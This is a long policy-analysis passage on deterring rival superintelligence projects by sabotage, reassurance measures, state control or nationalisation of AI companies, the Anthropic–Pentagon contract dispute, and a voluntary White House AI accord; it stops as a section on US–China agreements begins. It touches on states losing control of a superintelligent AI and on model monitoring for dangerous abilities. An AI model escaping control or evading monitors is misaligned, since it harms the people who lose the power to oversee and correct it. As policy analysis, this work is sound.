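A superintelligence built by one country would endanger the others whether or not that country kept control of it. If the country kept control, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage and dominate its rivals. If it lost control, the AI could harm its rivals as badly as the country itself. Threatened states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that foresaw this would not start one. Someone who doubts that any country could dominate the rest can still accept the argument about loss of control.

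Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine a state escalating from espionage to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The state would escalate only as far as it had to, and each step would give the rival another chance to back down.

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with two other policies, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Threats work much less well on terrorists than on governments, which have a lot to lose, so states should also keep advanced chips and dangerous models out of terrorists' hands. According to the paper, the United States and China share an interest in doing this. Competitiveness means using AI widely in the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply. States would still compete in almost every use of AI, but they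 would not try to dominate one another with it, which is why the paper opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM and MAD differ in most of the ways that matter to a government deciding whether to act:

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is against | The attacker's cities and government | The rival's AI project, and other targets if milder steps fail |
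| When a state carries it out | After a nuclear attack begins | Before the rival completes its superintelligence |
| How visible the trigger is | Satellites and radar detect missiles within minutes | Spies must judge the progress of secret research |
| How long the damage lasts | Decades | Perhaps months or years, until the rival rebuilds |

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to act before a rival's AI project succeeds, whereas under mutual assured destruction (MAD) it can wait until missiles are in the air. It therefore has to rely on forecasts that the project will succeed and that the resulting AI will endanger it. Either forecast could be wrong, and a successful attack would destroy the evidence needed to check them.

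In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and find that MAIM clearly has none of them. Under nuclear deterrence, for example, nobody can mistake an attack for anything else, the victim knows who attacked it, and enough of its weapons survive for it to hit back.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A saboteur does not have to survive a first strike, and the project stops even if nobody finds out who sabotaged it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

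This answers the objections about retaliation, but Iran is an awkward example because deterrence failed there. The threat of attack did not persuade its government to give up enriching uranium, and in 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites. MAIM would ideally make such a preventive attack unnecessary.

### The argument in three claims

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025) reduces the argument to three claims. For simplicity, it treats the United States as the leader and China as the threatened state. The two could swap roles, and Russia may have even more reason than China to interfere, because it has little chance of competing in AI.

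1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI projects.
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney concludes from them that threatened or actual sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Delaney also argues that governments should want this outcome, because the safest likely route to superintelligence is for both countries to advance slowly together while each can still disable the other's work.

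He puts the first claim at about 70%, the second at 60% if the first is true, and the third at 60% if the first two are true. Multiplying these gives the prediction a probability of about 25%. One commenter on the essay chose 90%, 95% and 70%, which gives about 60%, but was thinking mostly of cyberattacks. These personal judgements are useful mainly for showing where people disagree.

### Would China expect to lose everything?

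This claim is about what Chinese leaders believe, so it could be true even if superintelligence would not let the United States disarm China. Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons for Chinese leaders to stay calm. China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, it could probably steal an American model, and its nuclear weapons would probably survive an attempt to disarm it.

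Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence explosion could make even such a short lead decisive. They add that most leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence explosion, and that a government cannot base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it does not fear this yet. Delaney forecasts a 70% chance that China's awareness will grow as AI improves.

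The reader who chose 90% expects the Communist Party to start worrying once AI can help criminals or foreign governments with hacking and biological weapons, and adds that China could sabotage American projects just to keep up, even without believing in a decisive advantage. A more sceptical reader thinks old party officials are unlikely to become confident that superintelligence threatens their rule, partly because Chinese technology executives could tell them that China is close behind.

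Progress would also have to happen at the right speed. If it is very fast, China may not notice until it is too late to intervene, and if it is slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead for China to need to intervene.

### Would China sabotage American projects?

China would need to know when to act. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence and thinks it fails mainly on those about red lines. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the red line. The threatening state must be able to see when the rival crosses it, and both states must understand where it is.

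Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is the latest point at which anyone could react, and that the research might then move too quickly for a response. AI also takes over research gradually, so a developer could automate a little more each month without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this tactic salami slicing.

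Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. If China objected to an American project, it could make that clear with early, minor sabotage.

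MAIM's proponents are right that vague threats can work, but China would still have to know how far American AI projects had got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than they acknowledge. The uncertainty over when Anthropic's models reached the company's own thresholds for speeding up AI research supports this. If the developer and its evaluators find it this hard to tell when a model has reached a threshold, a foreign intelligence service will probably find it harder.

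Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line unless it can tell when the rival has crossed it, and it cannot tell without inspections. The state could threaten something else the rival values, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

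Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with ordinary espionage, which needs nobody's permission, and later develop into inspections. This only partly resolves the circularity, because the spies' early reports would have to be good enough to justify the first acts of sabotage.

Sabotaging a rival's AI projects also risks war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that under the 2018 American nuclear policy, a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this same sort of vague threat as a success. If it deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centres, including the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

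A missile attack would be much more dangerous than a cyberattack. Delaney notes that China apparently cannot launch a long-range missile strike that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear. History also suggests that governments are careful about which countries they bomb. Israel attacked nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and the United States also attacked Iran's, but none of the countries attacked could reply with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first nuclear test in 1964, but decided against it.

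Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND similarly find in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and last.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 430* (2025) that people naturally want to inform governments about powerful AI, but that this finding complicates the case for doing so. The beliefs that make an attack more likely are largely the same ones used to argue that AI is a strategic prize. An American official who persuades Beijing that whoever wins AI wins everything is therefore giving it a reason to attack American data centres.

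In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticise the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They also say that any race to superintelligence carries the danger of premature attacks, with or without MAIM.

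The danger would exist without the theory, but a government that adopted it would prepare its attacks in advance, announce some of them and expect its rivals to do the same. If a crisis then broke out over Taiwan, each side would already have plans to attack the other's data centres.

Covert cyberattacks are much more likely than missile strikes, since states already spy on and sabotage one another's computers. The reader who gave this claim 95% was thinking of cyberattacks and put direct strikes at about 20%.

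### Would the United States back down?

Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world. China could also make it easier for the United States to back down by limiting its own AI development in return, and an American president could claim to be slowing down for safety reasons. But a president who had promised to win the race or who thought China was bluffing might still refuse. China has a history of issuing "final warnings" without acting on them.

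Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers the sabotage, so it might as well defy the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection to answer it.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the United States, a project to build it costs 5, and China's sabotage would succeed 90% of the time. The project's expected value is still 10 − 5 = 5, so the United States should go ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to deter it, or more than 99.5% if the prize were worth 1,000. Believing in a huge prize makes China more willing to sabotage the project, but it also makes the United States more willing to risk sabotage.

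Sabotage is probably not that reliable. Abecassis observes that developers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to the last good copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, in which players act out an AI race, the two sides often slow each other down through sabotage, but neither has ever stopped the other.

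Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild a data centre, spread its training across many sites or move underground. Similarly, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and secret nuclear weapons programme.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's leading projects are easy targets. These projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. The companies' security is poor, and rivals could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take so much time and money that a project would fall behind.

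These arguments are more convincing about the present than about the next decade. A reader of Delaney's essay calculates that if training becomes about three times as efficient each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $4 million in five years. Many more organisations could hide a project of that size. Attacking chip suppliers instead would mean attacking the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea, and would reduce the attacker's own future supply of chips.

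If sabotage can only delay a project, a threat strong enough to deter must include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks this would make MAIM much more dangerous, because threats of punishment tend to escalate more than threats to stop the other side from succeeding.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. It would force the rival to spend money on protection and encourage it to choose less threatening methods. A rival that refused all talks and kept going would also reveal its intentions. These benefits are real but much smaller than the original promise that no state would make the bid.

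### Whether it would happen, and whether it would last

States could sabotage one another's AI without producing stability. These are separate claims, though people often treat MAIM as a single one. Delaney's 25% is only the chance that threats or attacks delay American development by at least six months and that the United States gives way. He treats separately the question of whether the arrangement would then last for years or whether one country would secretly try to reach superintelligence.

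His figures also imply about a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That might lead to war, or the two countries might keep racing while attacking each other's computers, as in the exercises Abecassis describes. The reader who gave the prediction 60% expects constant, low-level sabotage for a few years, until training becomes cheap enough to hide or AI makes the defences so good that China decides to speed up its own project instead.

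Whether a government should want MAIM depends on which outcome it fears most. Delaney compares three: a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a joint slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not resist. Forcing a long pause may be worth the risk of nuclear war if superintelligence is nearly impossible to make safe without one. If making it safe is fairly easy, a pause gains little and that risk is hard to justify.

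The two views lead to opposite policies. A government that preferred MAIM to an American race would put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and leave their security weak enough for foreign spies to monitor the work. One that preferred the race would harden and disperse its data centres and promise severe retaliation.

Weak security also conflicts with the nonproliferation policy in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If Chinese intelligence can watch and disable a model, it can probably steal it too, and other thieves may soon be able to do the same. Security that keeps out criminals and terrorists but lets in the best state hackers will be hard to maintain as AI makes criminals better at hacking.

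Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or the concentration of chips in large data centres. Other states can see these, which would solve much of the observation problem. But an earlier line would also delay many useful kinds of AI. American companies have already built enormous data centres, and telling them to scale back is harder than telling them not to expand past a limit.

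### Reassuring a frightened rival

A threat works better if the other side believes that complying will keep it safe. The leading country can also reduce the danger by showing that it would not use superintelligence to destroy anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of earning trust, and examine how the United States might earn it, a strategy they call restraint.

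A promise of restraint by the United States would have to hold even after the country became much more powerful, when a penalty that matters to it today might seem trivial. Its leaders might also be replaced, or develop new ambitions once domination was possible.

Spending money to look peaceful would not convince rivals, because an aggressive government would do it too. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals and lose 50 in a war now. It would pay 10 for a show of restraint, avoid the war and dominate everyone later, for a net gain of 90. A peaceful government would also pay 10 to avoid the war, so rivals could not tell from the payment which kind of government they faced. A penalty that the government pays only if it breaks its promise is more useful, but in Patell and Guest's model it must be at least as large as the gain from domination, here 100.

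Private diplomatic assurances are weak evidence of a country's intentions, because a government can easily give them without meaning them. Public promises are slightly stronger evidence, since breaking them would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might have no way to punish a country that had become much more powerful than they were. Appointing cautious people to senior military posts would help a little, but only while they held those posts.

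Congress could make it harder for a president to attack first. The War Powers Resolution requires presidents to report military action within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. But administrations have argued that some air strikes do not count as hostilities, and an attack using AI might be over long before the 60 days ran out. One proposed reform covered only operations that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long, so it might have missed such an attack. A better law would provide some reassurance by making a surprise attack politically riskier.

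The United States could also train its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Developers already write documents that describe how their models should behave, and they could include this principle. Doing so would have some value as a signal but would be a poor guarantee. Anyone with a model's weights can easily remove such training, and China could not be sure that the United States had no secret model without it. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might invent something that engineers could turn into a weapon.

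Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals would be more credible if they worked:

- **Chips held abroad.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked the rival.
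- **Weapons that can only defend.** These would fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would have to check that they made up most of the American arsenal and that nobody could trick their sensors. A missile that switches itself off in another country's airspace would be easier to check, because it only has to know where it is.
- **Automatic penalties.** A mechanism would cut the power to military data centres, for example, if it detected an American first strike. A false alarm could be disastrous, and a rival would have every reason to cause one.

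Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept measures like these today, and they aren't sure it should. They are more optimistic about combining several of the modest steps, because a rival is unlikely to be certain of the worst.

Suppose China would risk a war only if it saw more than a 15% chance of being destroyed otherwise. Suppose also that it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China. The overall risk is 18%. If reassurance lowered that last chance to 40%, the overall risk would fall to 12%, and China would hold back. But if China were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it first, the same reassurance would lower the risk only from 60% to 40%, still far above 15%.

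However, promises of restraint do not reduce the risk of losing control of an AI. A Chinese leader who completely trusted the Americans might still want to sabotage a project if its makers could not control the AI. Addressing that fear requires evidence that the AI is safe, which treaty language and appointments cannot provide.

Some researchers at RAND would rather make societies harder to hurt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient without disrupting American progress, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Protecting missiles from a surprise attack made the Cold War safer because neither side had to fire first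 to avoid losing its weapons. But a well-protected AI project might look to China more like a missile defence, which would let its owner attack without fearing retaliation. Resilience is most likely to reassure a rival if it protects hospitals, power grids and command systems on both sides.

Nearly all these proposals assume that the US government can speak for American AI, most of which belongs to private companies. Foreign governments may not see much difference between those companies and the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. A promise from the US government would therefore have to cover what the companies do, and China would want to know whether the government could make the companies comply.

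## State control of AI companies, up to nationalisation

No federal law gives an American president clear authority to order a company to stop training an AI model. A president who promised China a slowdown would have to persuade the companies, stretch an existing law to cover them or ask Congress for a new one. Officials who want to win a race worry instead that private developers may be careless about spies or refuse to do what the armed forces want. Both problems lead people to propose more state control, up to nationalisation, which means transferring ownership or decisive control of AI companies to the state.

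### From buying AI to owning it

Most kinds of state control stop well short of ownership:

| Form of control | What the state can decide that it could not before |
|---|---|
| Purchasing contracts | What the AI it buys must do, and how its own staff may use it |
| Voluntary accords | Nothing it can enforce, though it can criticise a company that breaks its word |
| Security rules | How companies guard their models, who may work on them and which foreigners may use them |
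| Licensing | Whether a company may train or release a particular model |
| Emergency production powers | Whose orders a company fills first |
| Equity stakes | How to spend a share of the profits and, with enough votes, who sits on the board |
| Full ownership | Who runs the company, what it builds and whom it sells to |
| Secret state project | All of that, and who may know about it |

The order is rough, because the terms of an arrangement can matter more than its type. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but no seat on its board. It has more control over US Steel, where a single "golden share" obtained two months earlier lets the president veto plans such as moving the headquarters.

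A state can also take decisive control without buying anything. An agency that could refuse to license any new model could in effect choose what every AI company built. Licensing would probably be enough to keep a promise to China to limit training, since the government would only need the power to stop companies, not to run them.

### What advocates want control for

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the US government to keep AI secrets from China and reach superintelligence first. In *Situational Awareness* he predicts that a government effort he calls "The Project" will be under way by some time between late 2026 and 2028, with a few hundred leading researchers working at a secure site. He doubts that start-ups can protect their models from Chinese intelligence, and he would rather have superintelligence under a military chain of command than under a company's executives. He doesn't insist on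 literal nationalisation, and suggests the companies might instead work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also wanted victory, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in November 2024 (quoted in Tegmark 2024, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*). Its proposals were milder than the name suggests: multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a priority rating that would put the industry's orders for supplies ahead of other customers'. On the scale above, this combines purchasing with emergency production powers, and the companies would keep their owners.

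The Manhattan Project had no existing nuclear industry to nationalise. The government built and owned the plants, and companies such as DuPont ran them under contract. A modern version would start with a large private industry already in place. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, which is roughly 2% of US GDP and about five times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP in its most expensive year.

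Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants public ownership to take power away from the AI industry's owners. He argued for it in a column on 30 October 2026, which he reposted three days later with a new preface. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and calls control of it a question of sovereignty. Some readers had thought he was proposing a bailout, and one told him about the large sums France paid owners when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. He replied that AI's owners should get nothing.

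Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. That power falls well short of confiscating a company. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes. So Congress would have to pass a law to allow confiscation, and the owners would probably receive substantial compensation.

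Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. Senior Trump administration officials have reportedly had preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two plans could give the government very different amounts of control, because half the votes might let officials veto most of what a company builds, while a right to a tenth of the profits would give them no say in it.

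These aims conflict. A secret military project would suit Aschenbrenner, but Ackerman is alarmed that AI is already becoming embedded in what he calls the "Security State". Public ownership also doesn't guarantee public control. Nationalising a company could make it easier for one person to seize power if the president appointed its managers and its AI obeyed them.

Sharing a project between countries would reduce that danger. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project grows powerful enough to become a world government in practice. It argues that taking this possibility seriously strengthens the case for a project led by a coalition of democratic governments, with fixed votes for each member and an explicit expiry date. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty.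 But those promises would be as hard to make credible as American promises of restraint, and a coalition with that much power might ignore the expiry date.

### Objections to a takeover

A national project could provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They distinguish an advantage that leaves a rival's nuclear deterrent intact from a "strategic monopoly" that removes it. A state might seek only the first, but its rivals could not be sure of that and would have to plan for the second.

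It is less clear how much of this danger comes from state ownership. Hendrycks and colleagues write that several privately financed "AI Manhattan Projects" aiming at superintelligence are already under way. A Chinese leader who agreed might feel threatened by these projects whoever owned them. Still, a private company can plausibly claim that it wants customers, and a Pentagon takeover would make that claim hard to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues do not object to state involvement as such, since their nonproliferation policy depends on governments.

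Tegmark calls an AGI race "a suicide race" because he expects AGI to set off an intelligence explosion and believes nobody knows how to control the result. He wants the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science, health care and defence instead. He overstates his case when he claims that the world's leading experts agree about this, since they differ widely on how likely a disaster is.

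He objects to anyone building AGI, whether OpenAI or a laboratory run by the Army. If he is right, the government needs the power to stop companies from building it. So although he opposes a Manhattan Project for AGI, his argument would require the government to have more control over companies than it has today.

In an article for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer opposes any state ownership of AI companies. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and argues that both replace competition with politics because officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He also fears that government co-ownership of AI systems could threaten free speech, and would rather handle AI's risks and profits through general regulation and broad taxes.

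This is a good argument while nobody knows which approach to AI is best. Separate companies can make different bets, but a single state project that backed the wrong design might take years to admit it. The argument is weaker for a model so dangerous that its developer will not sell it, because competition for customers has little effect on what happens to it. Thierer also treats profit-sharing and full ownership as versions of the same mistake, though a government that shared profits without voting rights could not choose a company's technical approach.

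AI could become essential to armed forces without governments taking over AI companies. Bombers depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, yet the US government didn't nationalise those industries. It guards the bombers' final designs and buys most of the rest from private suppliers. If a model is useful in war only once the armed forces have combined it with secret data and equipment, they can protect those and buy the model. A model that could design weapons or break into networks without further help would be closer to a finished weapon, and a government would have much more reason to control it tightly.

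In 2026 the US government has treated AI companies like ordinary suppliers in some ways but not in others. The military has relied on a commercial model in its classified networks, as it would on any other purchased component. But in June the government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, a restriction it would be unlikely to impose on a steel supplier.

### One Western project or several

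State control could also mean merging the leading Western developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how a merger would affect race pressure, information security and the concentration of power.

A single project would have no Western competitors, so it would face less pressure to skip safety work. The gain might be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete, and the government could instead restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also has some benefits, since rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

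The effect on the race with China is much harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips might speed up American work and lengthen the United States' lead, which would leave more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response. The table below uses invented figures. It assumes that if neither side merges its projects, the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 30 months away.

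| Illustration | US arrives after | China arrives after | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several US projects | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| One US project takes 25% less time; China does not respond | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| One US project takes 25% less time; China does the same | 18 months | 22.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Bureaucracy limits the US saving to 10%; China also saves 10% | 21.6 months | 27 months | 5.4 months |

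If both countries cut their time by the same proportion, the American lead shrinks. In this illustration, a merger that cuts the United States' time by 25% lengthens its lead only if China responds by cutting its own time by less than 20%. Some people who have thought about mergers expect bureaucracy to slow American progress drastically, which could remove the lead but might give safety researchers more time.

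Forethought suspects that a merger could also make the government less willing to use a longer lead to improve safety. A president who had merged the companies to beat China would find it politically awkward to stop development when the US was close to winning.

Merging AI companies into one project could make model theft more or less likely, depending on how well the government would protect the companies if they stayed separate. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and would probably get the government's best help, but it would also be a more valuable target. Suppose three companies each had an independent 20% chance of having their model stolen. The chance of at least one theft would be 49%. One merged project might face more determined attacks and have a 35% chance of theft, which is still lower. But if the government helped each of the three companies cut its risk to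 10%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 27%, and keeping them separate would be safer.

A merged project meant to beat China might also employ more people than the three companies together, and any of them could be a spy. Any improvement in security might stop a criminal gang but only encourage Chinese intelligence to try harder. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to slow the spread of dangerous AI in general than to stop China from stealing a model.

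Merging AI companies into a single project would concentrate power, since it would remove both the competitors best able to spot wrongdoing and the commercial pressure to sell advanced AI widely. It would also tie the project more closely to the White House, because a president can supervise one project much more closely than five.

Good design could limit the damage. For example, the state might let a single closely watched project do the most expensive part of the training, while many companies adapted the resulting model and competed to sell it. Congress could forbid the project to lobby or buy media companies. But whoever controlled the project could try to reverse these policies once it was powerful, and reversing a policy is easier than abolishing competitors.

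Forethought concludes that one project would probably be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that nobody should be confident either way. The conclusion depends on China responding strongly, on the government being able to regulate and protect separate companies, and on power being much less concentrated without a merger. If one company were about to leave all the others behind, merging them would do little to concentrate power further.

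The note called it "pretty feasible" to regulate racing between Western companies. That looks more doubtful than it did in 2024, because by early December 2026 Washington had produced only a voluntary accord. The case for keeping several companies grew stronger that year, when one of them refused a government demand.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, began with a purchasing contract. The contract was worth $200 million, and Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company let the department use Claude for weapons development, intelligence analysis and offensive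 cyber operations. Anthropic prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and the company refused two days later. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the appeals court's opinion.

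The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside the designation under the first law, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She found that a company openly enforcing its contract terms was not an adversary.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law, which covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even when done with what Judge Gregory Katsas called "noble intentions". It thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

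The courts also disagreed about the government's motives. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The appeals court found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

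The exclusion is a limited form of state control. It is a purchasing decision, backed by a security law, that binds the department and its contractors. It does not let the government retrain Claude, take its weights or stop Anthropic from selling it to anyone else. But it does make refusing the government's demands riskier. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Nearly all developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading of "manipulate" could apply to any of them.

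The department has a serious argument about who should decide, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". But under "any lawful use", the president decides whether to use any kind of autonomous weapon or surveillance that Congress has not prohibited.

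The department still bought similar AI from companies that accepted its terms, but Anthropic's refusal forced the disagreement into court, where the public could read about it. If the state had owned the only project, there would have been no contract to refuse and probably no lawsuit.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and put an independent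 board committee in charge of the whole system.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and appears to have no legal force. The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe how they test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. But the signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

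The promises have since become more specific. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates make a broken promise easier to notice. A company that falsely told customers it had kept its promises might face a lawsuit for deception, but one that withdrew from the accord would probably face only criticism.

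On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Michael. Trump did not say what authority the group would have, and nothing released at the time gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the task force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, so the report would be due in the first half of February 2027.

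The Force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A task force cannot give itself the power to punish a company that ignores it, even if this sounds like an order from a regulator.

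The Force's members do have powers of their own. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceptive practices, and Michael's department can decline to buy from them. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a separate task force that the Justice Department has set up to coordinate its AI investigations and lawsuits and to deal with Clayton's group. AI companies therefore have reasons to cooperate with the Force, though Congress has given the Force no new powers over AI. It belongs beside the voluntary accords on the scale, at least until its report leads to something stronger.

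### How China directs its companies

The Chinese government does not own most of the country's leading AI developers, and it seldom needs ownership to control them. It in effect licenses public chatbots through a security assessment, and it influences which chips companies buy and use. Many private companies have Communist Party committees, and in 2021 a state-backed fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint a director, much as Trump later used a golden share in US Steel. The biggest difference from the United States is that a Chinese company that resists is unlikely to get help from the courts. Anthropic sued the US government and won one of its two cases. When the Chinese authorities halted the record share offering of the payments company Ant Group in November 2020, a few days after Jack Ma, the founder of its parent company Alibaba, publicly criticised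 financial regulators, no court was likely to overrule them. If the Chinese government agreed to limit AI training, it could probably make its companies comply within days, while the US government would probably need a new law.

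## Agreements between states, from hotlines to shared limits

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI training. In 2026 they agreed to warn each other about AI accidents and to keep talking, and a member of Trump's cabinet says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Agreements like these are the easiest to reach, because neither side has to slow down. Harder ones require each state to give up more and to know more about the other:

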